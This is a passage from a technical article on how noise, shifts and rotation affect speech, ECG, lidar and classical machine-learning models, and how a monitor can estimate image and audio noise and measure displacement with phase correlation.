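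Running a speech detector first, so that the recogniser receives only the audio that seems to contain speech, largely solves this. When Barański and colleagues joined speech to non-speech sounds, the detector Silero cut Whisper's WER from 104.8% to 8.0%. But a detector can discard real speech. When Mansoor and colleagues used Silero before Whisper on whispered English, the WER rose from 10.1% to 51.4%. That test had only 16 recordings of one speaker, but across 107 speakers the WER still rose from 11.5% to 38.3%.

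Retraining involves the same trade-off. A Malay version of Whisper trained partly on non-speech audio wrote words for only 17% of Zolkepli's silent clips, but it also recovered only 41% of short spoken phrases, compared with 70% for Large-v3. Zolkepli then trained Large-v3 on non-speech audio and spoken examples of the phrases it tends to invent. The best version wrote words for 2.4% of silent clips and recovered 83% of the spoken phrases, but it still wrote words for 48% of real recordings without voices.

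### Heart traces and machine vibration

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity as a series of voltages measured on the skin. *Investigating the Generalizability of ECG Noise Detection Across Diverse Data Sources* (2025) describes four common disturbances: slow baseline drift, hum from the mains supply, muscle activity and body movement. Standard filters can remove drift, hum and weak muscle activity, but not movement or strong muscle activity.

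Subtracting a median filter's output from a signal can remove drift. Suppose five neighbouring readings are 2.0, 2.1, 3.5, 2.1 and 2.2, where 3.5 is the peak of a heartbeat and the rest have drifted up from zero. The median is 2.1, and subtracting it leaves a peak of 1.4. Subtracting the mean would leave only 1.12, because the peak pulls the mean up to 2.38.

*DeepArrhythmia* (2026) added drift and Gaussian noise to heart traces containing 5,374 beats, at SNRs from 24 down to 6 dB. Drift had almost no effect at any level, because the software applies a median filter first. Gaussian noise made little difference down to 12 dB but lowered accuracy at 6 dB, mainly for two rare kinds of beat and for ventricular beats, which the model has to recognise by their shape. A monitor should therefore measure noise in the filtered trace, because in the raw trace it would give the same reading for drift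 and Gaussian noise at 6 dB.

The effect of noise also depends on the task. Atrial fibrillation, a rhythm disorder, shows largely in the irregular spacing of the beats, which should remain detectable under more noise than their shape. In *Atrial Fibrillation Detection with Arbitrary Leads via a Codebook-Based Reconstruction-Classification Framework* (2026), drift, hum and muscle noise at 10 dB only slightly reduced performance. Noise can still matter for this task, though. *Diffusion-Based Electrocardiography Noise Quantification via Anomaly Detection* (2025) reports that a classifier separating normal rhythm from atrial fibrillation became less accurate as a measured quality score fell.

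Time shifts cause the same trouble as image shifts, since networks for signals also have strides. According to *Don't Think It Twice* (2024), the error from misaligned pooling is small if the sampling is fast compared with the signal. For a sine wave of amplitude *A* and frequency *f*, sampled *r* times a second, neighbouring samples differ by at most

2*A* sin(π*f*/*r*).

When a vibration sensor takes 10,000 samples a second, a 50 Hz hum changes by at most 3% of its amplitude from one sample to the next. The 3,000 Hz ringing that a damaged bearing might produce can change by up to 162%, so a delay of one sample can change the pooled values completely. The problem gets worse with depth, because after five layers with a stride of 2, only one value remains for every 32 samples. Even the hum could then differ by 96% of its amplitude from one value to the next.

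One remedy, which *Learning with Category-Equivariant Representations for Human Activity Recognition* (2025) applies to wearable motion sensors, is to give the model the strength of each frequency instead of the raw signal. A cyclic shift by *t* places multiplies the *r*-th frequency component of a *T*-sample signal by e^(−2πi*rt*/*T*), which has magnitude 1, so the strength stays the same. As with images, the guarantee does not cover realistic shifts, and the model also loses the order of events.

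The same paper removes the effect of rotation by combining the sensor's three axes into √(*x*² + *y*² + *z*²). Accelerations of (3, 4, 0) and (0, 0, 5) both become 5, so the device's orientation no longer matters, but the model can no longer distinguish vertical from sideways acceleration.

### Lidar point clouds

A lidar scanner times reflected laser pulses to produce a point cloud, a list of *x*, *y* and *z* coordinates. PointNet, an early and influential network for such data, passes every point through the same small network and takes the maximum of each resulting feature over all points. Its output therefore depends on the points' coordinates but not on their order.

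Turning an object about the vertical axis leaves every height unchanged. For example, a quarter turn moves the point (1, 0, 2) to (0, 1, 2). Tipping the object over can move the same point to (2, 0, −1), below the ground. A network that has learned that a chair's back is higher than its seat can still use this after a turn about the vertical axis, but not when the chair is on its side.

In 2021, Congyue Deng and colleagues measured the difference on ModelNet40, a collection of computer-designed objects in 40 categories. DGCNN, a network, compares each point with its nearest neighbours. Its "vector" version stores each feature as an arrow in space that turns with the object. The percentages of correct answers are rounded.

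| Network | Trained and tested on vertical turns | Trained on vertical turns, tested on free rotation | Trained and tested on free rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 86 | 20 | 75 |
| DGCNN | 90 | 34 | 89 |
| DGCNN, vector version | 90 | 90 | 90 |

Training on free rotation almost closes the gap for DGCNN but not for PointNet. The objects are complete and isolated, whereas a real scanner captures only the side facing it. The figures are therefore better evidence for the mechanism than for error rates on a road.

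Arbitrary rotation matters more for a robot that picks parts out of a bin than for a vehicle, because cars and pedestrians rarely turn upside down. On a vehicle, a small tilt of the scanner is the more likely problem. If the mount slips by 2 degrees, a point 50 metres ahead appears about 1.7 metres too high or too low, roughly the height of a person.

Sensor jitter, the random error in each measured distance, mostly distorts fine detail. If two points on a flat wall are 5 cm apart and each distance has an error of 2 cm, the errors typically differ by 2.8 cm, which makes the wall seem tilted by about 30 degrees. Between points 50 cm apart, the same errors give a tilt of only 3 degrees. Networks that rely on close neighbours, such as DGCNN, should therefore suffer most. In a 2022 benchmark by Jiawei Ren and colleagues, jitter hurt DGCNN more than PointNet. Stray points scattered around the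 object hurt PointNet far more than DGCNN, since PointNet keeps only the maximum of each feature across all points, and a single stray point can set that maximum.

### Trees, nearest neighbours and support vector machines

A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to its inputs. Suppose a tree reports a worn bearing if the vibration exceeds 4.0 mm/s, and the sensor's noise has a standard deviation of 0.2 mm/s. If the true vibration is 3.9 mm/s, it is half a standard deviation below the split, and noise pushes the reading over the split 31% of the time. If the true vibration is 3.0 mm/s, it is five standard deviations below, and noise changes the result less than once in a million readings. The tree's sensitivity to noise therefore depends on how close the true value is to a split.

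Many systems combine trees. With 100 trees whose splits are spread evenly between 3.5 and 4.5, a reading of 3.9 gets 40 votes for "worn" and a reading of 4.1 gets 60. The score now changes gradually, but the majority still switches at 4.0, so the final label flips just as often as before. However, the vote count shows when a decision is close.

In *Assessing robustness of machine learning models using covariate perturbations*, Prakash, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2024) compared three models that predict whether credit-card customers will default. They added noise to each customer's numerical data 100 times, scaled to 5% of each column's standard deviation. They measured volatility as the root mean square change in each customer's prediction, averaged over all customers. Volatility was 0.521 for boosted trees (which add up the scores of many small trees), 0.499 for a neural network and 0.422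 for a linear model.

After the noise, the boosted trees were still the best at ranking risky customers above safe ones. They had started well ahead, and volatility measures how much predictions change, regardless of whether they are right. The models' volatility ranking also depended on which columns changed. When Prakash and colleagues also altered categories such as education, the neural network became the most volatile because it relied on those columns more.

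Nearest-neighbour classification gives a new input the label of the most similar stored example. It tolerates noise much better than shifts when it compares raw pixels. Suppose the stored examples are 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, labelled "scratched", and 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, labelled "clean". A new part has the same scratch one pixel to the right, giving 0, 0, 0, 1, 0. Its squared distance is 2 from the scratched example and 1 from the clean one, so the method labels the part "clean".

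Random noise, by contrast, adds about the same amount to both squared distances. It typically changes the gap between them by 2σ‖*a* − *b*‖, where *a* and *b* are the stored examples. With σ = 0.1, that change is 0.2 here, while the gap for an unshifted scratch is 1.

A support vector machine compares the input with selected training examples and adds up weighted similarities. With the popular Gaussian kernel, the similarity of *x* and *x*′ is

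exp(−γ‖*x* − *x*′‖²),

where γ sets how quickly it fades with distance. Noise of σ = 0.1 on 100 inputs adds about 1 to the squared distance. If γ is 0.1, the similarity keeps 90% of its value. If γ is 10, it falls to almost nothing for every example, and all noisy inputs get the same default label.

Scaling the inputs matters just as much. Suppose the inputs are a motor's speed in revolutions per minute (rpm) and its vibration in mm/s. A speed error of 20 rpm adds 400 to the squared distance, while a serious rise in vibration of 3 mm/s adds only 9. Dividing each input by its standard deviation, say 500 rpm and 2 mm/s, changes these contributions to 0.0016 and 2.25.

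### Sensitivities by technology

The experiments behind this table used different strengths of noise, shift and rotation, so the table is a guide to what to test first on each kind of model, not a strict ranking.

| Technology | Most sensitive to | Reason | What a monitor could measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional image network | Strong noise, and rotation beyond the training range | Early kernels pass on noise, and each responds to one orientation | Noise level σ, rotation angle |
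| Vision transformer | Large rotations | Patches change both their contents and their position codes | Rotation angle |
| Vision-language model | Quarter turns | The language model makes little use of the angle in the encoder's output | Rotation angle |
| Speech recogniser | Competing voices, and audio without speech | Rival voices resemble the target, and without speech the model falls back on common phrases | SNR, number of voices, share of the clip containing speech |
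| Network for heart traces or vibration | Noise that filters cannot remove, and delays in fast signals | Noise hides the shape of events, and strides skip samples | Noise left after filtering, timing of the event in the window |
| Point-cloud network | Tilting and free rotation | Training objects stand upright | Tilt of the ground plane, scatter of points on flat surfaces |
| Decision tree or boosted trees | Noise near a split | A tiny change can lead down another branch | Distance to the nearest split, divided by σ |
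| Nearest neighbour on raw pixels | Small shifts | It compares pixels place by place | Offset from a reference position |
| Support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel | Noise, if γ is large or the inputs are unscaled | Similarity fades quickly with distance | Distance to the nearest support vector |

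## How can a monitor measure the noise in an input?

A deployed camera supplies only the noisy picture, so a monitor can't measure the noise by subtracting a clean copy and has to estimate σ instead. No formula can do this correctly for every picture, because a clean photograph of fine sand and a noisy photograph of a smooth wall can have nearly the same pixel values.

Estimators therefore assume that neighbouring pixels in ordinary pictures usually have similar true values but independent errors. Under that assumption, abrupt changes from one pixel to the next are mostly noise.

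Noise is easier to measure with a fixed camera. Rakhshanfar and Amer (2016) point out in *Estimation of Gaussian, Poissonian–Gaussian, and Processed Visual Noise and Its Level Function* that the difference between two pictures of a motionless scene contains only noise. Both pictures contribute errors, so the standard deviation of the difference is √2 × σ. If it is 14.1 on the 0-to-255 scale, σ is about 10. This method works as well on gravel as on a smooth wall, but it fails if anything moves or the light flickers. It also misses any error that is the same in both pictures, such as a pixel that always reads too high.

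### Filtering out the picture

In 1996, John Immerkær published a fast way to estimate the noise in a single image. It slides a 3 by 3 mask over the image, with rows (1, −2, 1), (−2, 4, −2) and (1, −2, 1). Every row and column of the mask sums to zero, so flat areas, steady gradients and straight horizontal or vertical edges give a response of 0.

Noise does not cancel. The squares of the nine weights add up to 36, so independent errors of level σ give a response with a standard deviation of 6σ. The average absolute value of a Gaussian error is √(2/π), or about 0.8, times its standard deviation. This gives the estimate

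σ = √(π/2) × (average absolute response) / 6.

For example, an average absolute response of 47.9 gives a σ of 10.

Diagonal edges do not cancel either. A patch with rows (0, 0, 1), (0, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 1) gives a response of 3. If the edge is 100 brightness levels high, the response is 300, which is typical of noise with a σ of 50. Nielsen therefore suggests adding a rotated version of the filter in *An Extension to a Filter Implementation of a Local Quadratic Surface*.

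Another remedy is to exclude the edges. In *Noise estimation in remote sensing imagery using data masking*, Corner, Narayanan and Reichenbach (2003) applied the same mask to satellite images and removed the pixels that an edge detector marked in the result. They then calculated the standard deviation in each block of 9 by 9 pixels and took the median. When they added noise with a σ of 0.71 brightness levels, the method gave 0.84 for an image of farmland and 1.26 for the rugged, forested Black Hills of South Dakota. Part of the excess may be real noise, because the images already contained some sensor noise, which the researchers counted as part of the picture.

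With stronger noise, the estimates were too low. For a σ of 3.16, the method gave 2.64 for the farmland and 2.51 for an artificial image of uniform grey. Using blocks of 25 by 25 pixels raised the estimate for the grey image to 2.99, but larger blocks made the estimates worse for weak noise in satellite images. So the estimates can be too high or too low. According to the software notes by Maier (2013), a version of Immerkær's filter tends to underestimate weak noise, whereas weak noise was overestimated in the Black Hills.

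### The median of the finest detail

David Donoho and Iain Johnstone introduced another widely used estimator in the 1990s. It is based on a wavelet transform, which splits an image into detail at different scales. In the simplest version, the software cuts the image into blocks of 2 by 2 pixels. If a block has *a* and *b* in its top row and *c* and *d* below them, its finest diagonal detail is

(*a* − *b* − *c* + *d*) / 2.

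A flat area or a steady gradient gives a coefficient of 0. Each of the four weights is ½ in size and their squares add up to 1, so noise of level σ gives coefficients with a standard deviation of exactly σ.

Institut Mines-Telecom's lecture slides *Wavelet denoising* (2018) explain how to calculate σ from the finest coefficients. If these coefficients contain only noise, half of them have absolute values below 0.6745σ, so dividing the median absolute coefficient by 0.6745 gives σ. For example, if the median is 6.7 on the 0-to-255 scale, σ is 6.7/0.6745, or about 9.9. On the 0-to-1 scale, that is 0.039.

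The median makes this estimator less sensitive to edges. If the true σ is 10 and edges produce coefficients of size 100 in a tenth of the blocks, an estimate from the average absolute coefficient would be about 21.5, while the median gives about 11.3. But the median doesn't protect the estimate if fine texture covers more than half of the picture, as it may in an aerial photograph of a forest.

Texture causes much more error in the noise estimate than chance does. A 224-by-224-pixel image has 12,544 blocks, enough to limit the random error to about 1%.

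### Patches and their eigenvalues

The most accurate classical estimators compare whole patches. The simplest patch is two neighbouring pixels. Suppose both pixels always have the same true value, which varies across the picture with a variance of 400, and each pixel has independent noise with a variance of 100. The sum of the two pixels then varies because of both the picture and the noise, but their difference varies only because of the noise. The covariance matrix of the patches has two eigenvalues, which are the variances along these two directions after both are scaled to unit length. They are 2 × 400 + 100 = 900 for the sum and 100 for the difference, so the smaller eigenvalue is the noise variance, σ².

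Larger patches work the same way. *An Efficient Statistical Method for Image Noise Level Estimation* (Chen, Zhu and Heng, 2015) uses every overlapping patch of 8 by 8 pixels, or 255,025 patches in a 512-by-512-pixel image. Each patch becomes a list of 64 numbers, or 192 in a colour image. Clean patches vary along only some of the 64 or 192 directions, because edges and gradients follow a limited number of patterns. Only noise varies along the remaining directions, so their eigenvalues should all equal σ².

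Earlier methods used the smallest eigenvalue as the estimate of σ². Chen and colleagues proved that this is too low on average, because the measured eigenvalues scatter around σ² and the smallest lies below it. Their formula gives the scatter a standard deviation of σ² × √(2/*s*) for *s* patches. That is 0.3% of σ² for 255,025 patches, but 5.7% for the 625 patches in a 32-by-32-pixel image. The formula treats the patches as independent, but neighbouring patches share most of their pixels, so the real scatter is probably larger.

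Their remedy is to average all the eigenvalues that contain only noise. To find them, the software compares the mean of the eigenvalues with their median. Eigenvalues that include part of the picture pull the mean above the median, so while the mean is higher, the software removes the largest eigenvalue and compares again. Suppose the eigenvalues are 900, 300, 104, 101, 100, 99 and 96. The mean is 243 and the median is 101. After the software removes 900 and then 300, the mean and median are both 100, and the square root gives a σ of 10. The smallest eigenvalue alone would have given 9.8. For colour patches, the method should work if at least 67 of the 192 directions contain only noise.

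This approach needs no flat areas, so it suits cluttered scenes. *Control Architecture and Design for a Multi-robotic Visual Servoing System* (2025), a paper on camera-guided factory robots, notes that real pictures often lack enough flat areas for the older methods. It favors selecting eigenvalues in this way over taking the smallest one.

### Accuracy and running time

*An Image Noise Level Estimation Based on Tensor T-Product* (Liu and Song, 2025) compares several estimators on 25 colour photographs with added Gaussian noise. Two are well-known eigenvalue methods from 2013, one by Stanislav Pyatykh and colleagues and the other by Xinhao Liu and colleagues. The latter method repeatedly estimates σ and discards patches with too much texture for that noise level. The table gives the lowest and highest estimates over the 25 photographs, on the 0-to-255 scale, and the average running time.

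| Estimator | True σ = 5 | True σ = 30 | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyatykh and colleagues | 5.04 to 5.30 | 28.93 to 30.33 | 4.65 s |
| Xinhao Liu and colleagues | 4.91 to 5.29 | 29.69 to 30.13 | 1.67 s |

The largest errors were about 6% for weak noise and 4% for strong noise. At σ = 5, the first estimator was too high for all 25 photographs, although the smallest eigenvalue tends to be too low. The photographs probably already contained a little noise or fine texture.

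*On the Posterior Distribution in Denoising* (2023) puts the typical error of good estimators at 0.5%. *Reconstruction-Aware Distribution Matching for Inverse Problems with Unpaired Data* (2026) gives a few percent for natural images, which fits the table better. Either error is small enough for most monitors, since a model's error rate seldom changes much between σ = 10 and σ = 10.5. But all these figures are for computer-generated noise with the same σ at every pixel.

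Both methods in the table are too slow for a camera that takes 30 pictures a second, though the tests used MATLAB on a computer with basic graphics hardware. Chen and colleagues measured their method to be nearly eight times as fast as the two methods in the table. Most of its computation is for the covariance matrix, which takes about a billion multiplications for a grey 512-by-512-pixel image, compared with about 2.3 million for Immerkær's filter. A monitor can use the filter on every frame and a slower method once a second, or use only a sample of the patches.

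Neural networks can also estimate noise. *Learning-based Noise Component Map Estimation for Image Denoising* (2021) presents SDNet, which estimates the noise level σ separately for each pixel, so it can handle noise that varies across the image. On 24 test images with uniform noise, its error at σ = 3 and σ = 5 was half that of the next-best method.

### Noise that depends on brightness

A real camera does not have a single σ. Because of shot noise, the variance grows with the number of photons, and the electronics add further noise that is the same in dark and bright areas. In raw sensor data, the variance at brightness *I* is therefore approximately

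σ²(*I*) = *aI* + *b*.

Suppose a monitor measures a variance of 8 in a flat area of brightness 20 and a variance of 44 in a flat area of brightness 200. Then *a* is (44 − 8)/(200 − 20) = 0.2, and *b* is 8 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. The noise level is 2.8 in the dark area and 6.6 in the bright one.

According to Rakhshanfar and Amer, estimators designed for uniform noise usually underestimate the noise in pictures where it varies with brightness. These estimators look for the patches that vary least, which tend to be dark in raw data. Rakhshanfar and Amer instead sort the patches by brightness and look for flat ones in each class. If an application needs a single number, they recommend the highest noise level in the picture. That seems right for a monitor too, unless the objects of interest are always in the dark areas.

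The camera's settings help because *a* is proportional to the gain, the factor by which the camera amplifies the sensor's signal. If the camera halves the exposure time, it collects half as many photons. Doubling the gain restores the brightness but doubles *a*, so shot noise at the same brightness rises by a factor of √2. An engineer can measure *a* and *b* once for each gain setting and store them in a table. As *Reconstruction-Aware Distribution Matching* points out, an industry standard covers this calibration, and the DNG file format for raw images can store both numbers.

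A dark frame, taken with the shutter closed, has no brightness or texture, so its variance gives *b* directly. It also shows faulty pixels and the extra noise that builds up in a warm sensor during long exposures. Many sensors have a few permanently covered rows at the edge, which provide some of this information with every picture.

Scene texture such as gravel doesn't affect a noise level predicted from the camera settings, but the prediction also doesn't include interference picked up by a cable. A monitor can compare the prediction with the σ measured from the image. If the measured σ is far higher, the scene has a lot of texture or the camera has a fault, and a dark frame can usually show which.

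The straight-line formula holds only for raw data. Cameras normally adjust colours and brighten dark areas before saving a picture, so the noise in the saved picture can be highest at almost any brightness. If only saved pictures are available, the monitor has to measure the noise separately for each brightness range.

### Speech and other signals

In a sound recording, pauses take the place of flat areas. The software cuts the recording into frames of perhaps 20 milliseconds, uses a speech detector to sort them into speech and pauses, and calculates the average power of each group. The pauses give the noise power *N*. The speech frames contain speech and noise together, with a total power *P*, so

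SNR = 10 × log₁₀((*P* − *N*)/*N*).

If *N* is 0.0001 and *P* is 0.0011, the SNR is 10 decibels. Without subtracting *N* from *P*, the result would be only slightly different, at 10.4 decibels, but when speech and noise are equally strong it would be 3 decibels instead of 0.

Rainer Martin's minimum-statistics method, published in 2001, estimates noise without a speech detector, since speech detectors become less reliable in noise. For each frequency band, it smooths the power over time and takes the lowest value in a window covering the last second or two. People pause often enough between words for this minimum to contain almost no speech. Since the minimum is lower than the average noise, the method multiplies it by a correction factor. The drawback is a delay when noise increases, so if a fan starts up, the estimate stays low until the quiet period has left the window.

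Separate estimates for each frequency band are also more informative than a single SNR, because they distinguish the rumble of a car, which is fairly harmless, from a hiss that covers the consonants.

Neither method handles competing voices well. A background talker also pauses, so a noise-floor tracker mostly treats that voice as speech and reports a high SNR. A monitor for an open-plan office therefore needs a separate way to detect multiple voices. SNR is meaningful only when the input contains speech, so the monitor also has to check for that.

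For machine vibration, a reading taken while the machine stands still can serve as the dark frame. It shows the noise of the sensor and its cable, but not vibration that starts later from neighbouring machines.

### Image-quality scores

A monitor could use a general score of image quality instead of estimating σ. BRISQUE (2012) and NIQE (2013) are no-reference scores, so they need no clean copy of the image. Both subtract the local average from each pixel and divide by the local contrast. In clean photographs, the resulting values have a characteristic distribution, which noise, blur and compression distort in different ways. BRISQUE uses a formula fitted to people's ratings to convert measurements of this distribution into a score. NIQE measures how far the distribution is from that of a collection of good photographs.

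People's ratings of image quality may not predict a model's errors well. A car may still be easy to detect in an image with ugly blur, and a small spot of dirt on the lens can hide a pedestrian in an otherwise excellent picture. Aher (2026), in *Safety-Critical Camera Reliability Monitoring for ADAS via Degradation-Aware Uncertainty Pattern Analysis*, added 12 kinds of damage to driving images and compared quality scores with the accuracy of an object detector. The correlation was 0.59 for BRISQUE, 0.73 for NIQE and 0.72 for PIQE, a similar quality score. At the thresholds used, none of the scores triggered a warning before the detector had lost a fifth of its accuracy.

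Newer scores based on neural networks have a related weakness. In *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds*, Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026) tested how well six such scores separated clean photographs from ones with noise, blur, weather effects or compression. They measured this with AUROC, the chance that a damaged picture gets a worse score than a clean one, where guessing gives 50%. The six scores reached 52% to 58% for the mildest damage and 60% to 73% for the strongest. A monitor trained on the internal values of object detectors reached 84% to 89% for the mildest damage and 96% to 97% for the strongest.

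Neither experiment included a direct estimate of σ, and sensor noise never reduced the accuracy of Aher's detector by as much as a fifth, so the missing warnings concern other kinds of damage. For noise alone, the better argument for σ is that it has a unit. An engineer can look up σ = 0.1 on the model's sensitivity curve, but a NIQE score of 6 could come from noise, blur or an unusual subject. A σ estimate can't detect fog, so an outdoor camera also needs another monitor. Aher's monitor, a network trained to recognise the 12 kinds of damage, takes 2.27 milliseconds per image on a fast graphics processor.

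### When the estimate is wrong

Grass, gravel and woven cloth are the usual causes of false readings. If their texture affects the filter like noise with a σ of 6, and the true noise has a σ of 2, the estimate is √(6² + 2²), or about 6.3. *NLH* (2019), a denoising method that estimates noise by comparing very similar pixels, also overestimates the noise wherever it is hard to tell apart from the picture, so it combines its local estimates into one for the whole picture. With a fixed camera, a monitor can do better by comparing each estimate with earlier ones of the same scene, because the contribution of a texture such as gravel hardly changes.

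The other common failures make the estimate too low, which is more dangerous because the monitor stays silent.

Clipping happens when a noisy value would fall outside the permitted range. In a black area, every negative error becomes 0, which reduces noise with a σ of 10 to a standard deviation of 5.8. An estimator that looks for the flattest patches may choose these areas, or an overexposed sky with no measurable noise. When the SDNet researchers clipped strongly noisy images to the valid range, four other estimators failed, while SDNet remained accurate. A simple precaution is to leave out blocks that contain the lowest or highest possible value.

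Clipping can also distort tests of an estimator. *Noise-Level Estimation from Single Color Image Using Correlations Between Textures* (2019) notes that the noise left after clipping is slightly weaker than the noise the tester added. To find the correct noise level after clipping, the paper measures how much each pixel varies across ten noisy versions of each picture.

JPEG compression removes the fine detail that most estimators depend on. It describes each block of 8 by 8 pixels as a sum of 64 wave patterns and rounds the strength of each pattern to a multiple of a fixed step. Noise with a σ of 10 changes each strength by about 10. If the step for the finest patterns is 40, strengths below 20 round to 0, which removes about 95% of the finest patterns in a flat area. The coarser patterns usually have smaller steps, so much of their noise remains, but an estimator that uses only the finest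 detail misses it. Strong compression can also leave visible block edges, which raise the estimate again.

Denoising inside the camera has a similar effect. Rakhshanfar and Amer found, in pictures from seven cameras, that the built-in filters removed fine noise but left coarser, blotchy noise. Suppose the original noise has a σ of 15 and the camera replaces each pixel with the average of a 3 by 3 block. The remaining noise has a σ of 5, but neighbouring errors are now similar, so Immerkær's mask mostly cancels them and gives an estimate of only 1.1. The filter has also blurred the picture, which may harm the model more than the noise would have. A monitor that gets such pictures should also measure sharpness, and treat an unusually clean but blurred picture as suspicious. Noise suppression in phones and headsets causes the same problem with speech. It silences the pauses, so the estimated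 SNR is high even if the suppression has also removed some consonants.

### Where to measure, and what a low reading means

Some of the hidden noise reappears when the software shrinks the picture. If it keeps every third pixel of the blurred picture above, the remaining errors no longer overlap, and Immerkær's mask gives the correct σ of 5. Rakhshanfar and Amer's estimator uses this effect by working on a smaller version of the picture.

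A monitor should measure noise both at the sensor and after resizing. The sensor reading is better for finding a camera fault, because the noise there still follows the formula for raw data. The reading after resizing describes what the model receives, so it is better for comparison with a sensitivity curve for noise in the model's input. The two readings can differ greatly if the software averages pixels when it shrinks the image. A monitor that used only the sensor reading would then raise needless alarms about noise that the averaging removes. Having both readings also lets the monitor detect when a software update changes the resizing method.

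A monitor is more likely to count texture as noise if it measures the image after resizing, because shrinking a picture packs the same detail into fewer pixels. Leaves that were smooth shapes in the large image may differ from pixel to pixel in the small one.

A low reading at both points makes strong random noise unlikely, but it doesn't protect against an adversarial example. If an attacker changes every pixel value by 2 levels out of 255 in a picture whose noise already has a σ of 5, the estimate rises only to √(5² + 2²), or about 5.4, even if the changes affect the estimator as noise does. A slightly rougher wall in the picture could raise it as much. An attacker who knows the estimator can raise it even less by using smooth changes, which Immerkær's mask cancels along with the rest of the picture.

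## How can a monitor measure translation and rotation?

A monitor can estimate noise from a single picture, but displacement exists only relative to a reference. If a bottle appears 40 pixels left of centre, the camera may have slipped, the bottle may have moved, or somebody may have put it there on purpose. These are the main references available:

| Reference | What the comparison reveals | Main weakness |
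|---|---|---|
| Previous frame | Vibration and sudden jolts | Small errors add up |
| Stored picture of the scene (a template) | Slow slipping of a fixed camera | The scene may change |
| Calibration target, such as a printed marker in a known place | Position and angle | It has to stay clean and in view |
| Gravity or the horizon | Tilt | It gives no information on turns about the vertical axis |
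| Another sensor on the same machine | Turn of one sensor relative to the other | Either sensor may have moved |
| Usual orientation of such scenes | Rotation of a single picture | Some scenes have no usual orientation |

If every comparison with the previous frame is off by 0.01 pixels in the same direction, a camera that takes 30 frames a second will seem to have moved 18 pixels after a minute. Comparing each frame with a fixed template avoids this build-up. In a factory, the engineer must also choose which region of the template to compare. The fixed edge of the conveyor shows whether the camera has moved, while the region containing the part on the belt shows whether that part has moved.

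### Phase correlation

Phase correlation is the standard way to measure a shift between two pictures. It uses the Fourier transform, which describes a picture as a sum of waves, each with a strength and a phase (its position within its cycle). A shift changes only the phases, in a regular way.

Take the row 5, 7, 9, 2 and its cyclic shift by one place, 2, 5, 7, 9. The Fourier transform gives four waves for each row:

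| Cycles per row | Strength in both rows | Phase in the first row | Phase in the second row | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23 | 0° | 0° | 0° |
| 1 | 6.4 | 231° | 141° | −90° |
| 2 | 5 | 0° | 180° | −180° |
| 3 | 6.4 | 129° | 219° | −270° |

A phase difference of +90° is the same as −270°, and +180° is the same as −180°. The phase changes by −90° for each cycle. A full cycle covers four places, so 90° corresponds to a shift of one place.

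In a real picture, the software does not read the shift from a table. If *X* and *Y* are the two transforms and *X*\* is the complex conjugate of *X* (the same strengths with the opposite phases), it calculates

*R* = *X*\**Y* / |*X*\**Y*|

for every wave. This is the normalised cross-power spectrum, which keeps the phase differences and sets all strengths to 1. Transforming *R* back gives a grid with a peak at the shift. In the example the result is 0, 1, 0, 0, with the peak at position 1, counting from 0.

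The method also works for a realistic shift, such as 4, 5, 7, 9, which gives −0.12, 0.98, 0.12, 0.02. The peak is slightly lower but in the same place. Larger shifts bring in more new content and lower the peak further. Software usually fades both pictures towards their edges first, which reduces this effect. If no clear peak remains, the monitor should report the displacement as unknown, not zero.

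Setting all strengths to 1 sharpens the peak, but a weak wave that is mostly noise then has as much influence as a strong one. *A Subpixel Registration Algorithm for Low PSNR Images* (2018) notes that phase correlation is therefore more sensitive to noise than plain cross-correlation, which keeps the strengths. Plain cross-correlation may be better for a camera that works in poor light.

The same calculation works on sound and vibration, where the peak gives a delay instead of a shift.

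### Turning a rotation into a shift

Phase correlation gives no clean peak for a rotated picture, because the pixels have moved by different amounts in different directions. *An FFT-based technique for translation, rotation, and scale-invariant image registration* (Reddy and Chatterji, 1996) extended phase correlation to cover rotation and zoom. It uses the strengths of the waves that make up the picture, which a shift does not affect. When the picture turns by 14 degrees, the pattern of strengths also turns by 14 degrees, always about its own centre.

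The software resamples this pattern on a log-polar grid, with the angle along one axis and the logarithm of the frequency along the other. Rotating the picture moves the pattern along the angle axis. With 256 steps per circle, each step is about 1.4 degrees, so a turn of 14 degrees moves the pattern by about 10 steps. Zooming multiplies all frequencies by the same factor, which adds a constant to their logarithms and so moves the pattern along the other axis. Phase correlation finds both movements. The software then turns and rescales the second picture to match the first, and uses phase correlation again to find the shift.

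The pattern of strengths looks the same after a half turn, so the method can't distinguish 14 degrees from 194. The software has to try both angles and keep the one that gives the higher peak in the last step.

In a satellite-image test in *Proceedings, XXth congress (Part 3)*, the Fourier method found simulated shifts of 12 and −10 pixels exactly and measured a 9-degree rotation as 9.09 degrees. *Alignment of Similarity-Transformed Images Based on Fourier–Mellin Transform Using Auxiliary Function Method* (Yamashita, Kinoshita and Kiya, 2026) used 15 pairs of 256-by-256-pixel crops from three photographs, with rotations of up to 30 degrees, some zoom and shifts of up to 5 pixels. The standard method's average errors for the three photographs ranged from 0.15 to 0.34 pixels and from 0.23 to 0.51 degrees. That method can place a peak only on a grid point, and searching between grid points as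 well reduced the errors to 0.03 to 0.06 pixels and about 0.1 degrees.

Rotation estimates are coarser for small images. In *Scale and Rotation Estimation of Similarity-Transformed Images via Cross-Correlation Maximization* (Yamashita, Kinoshita and Kiya, 2025), the crops were 64 pixels wide, so the angle grid had steps of 5.6 degrees. The average error was 1.7 degrees with the standard method and 1.2 degrees with the finer search. A monitor should therefore measure rotation on the full camera image, before the software shrinks it for the model.

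Noise sets a lower limit on these errors. Robinson and Milanfar (2004), in *Fundamental Performance Limits in Image Registration*, calculated the best precision that any unbiased method can reach. In the simplest case, with a clean template and a sideways shift, the standard deviation of the estimate is at least

σ / √(Σ*g*²),

where *g* is the difference in brightness between neighbouring pixels and the sum covers the whole picture. For a 256-by-256-pixel picture with a typical *g* of 5 levels and a σ of 10, the limit is 10/(5 × 256), or about 0.008 pixels. The errors that Yamashita and colleagues measured are several times larger, so in ordinary pictures the method itself, including its resampling and its treatment of the edges, probably matters more than noise. A blank wall has almost no brightness differences, which makes the sum tiny and the limit very high.

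### Matching feature points

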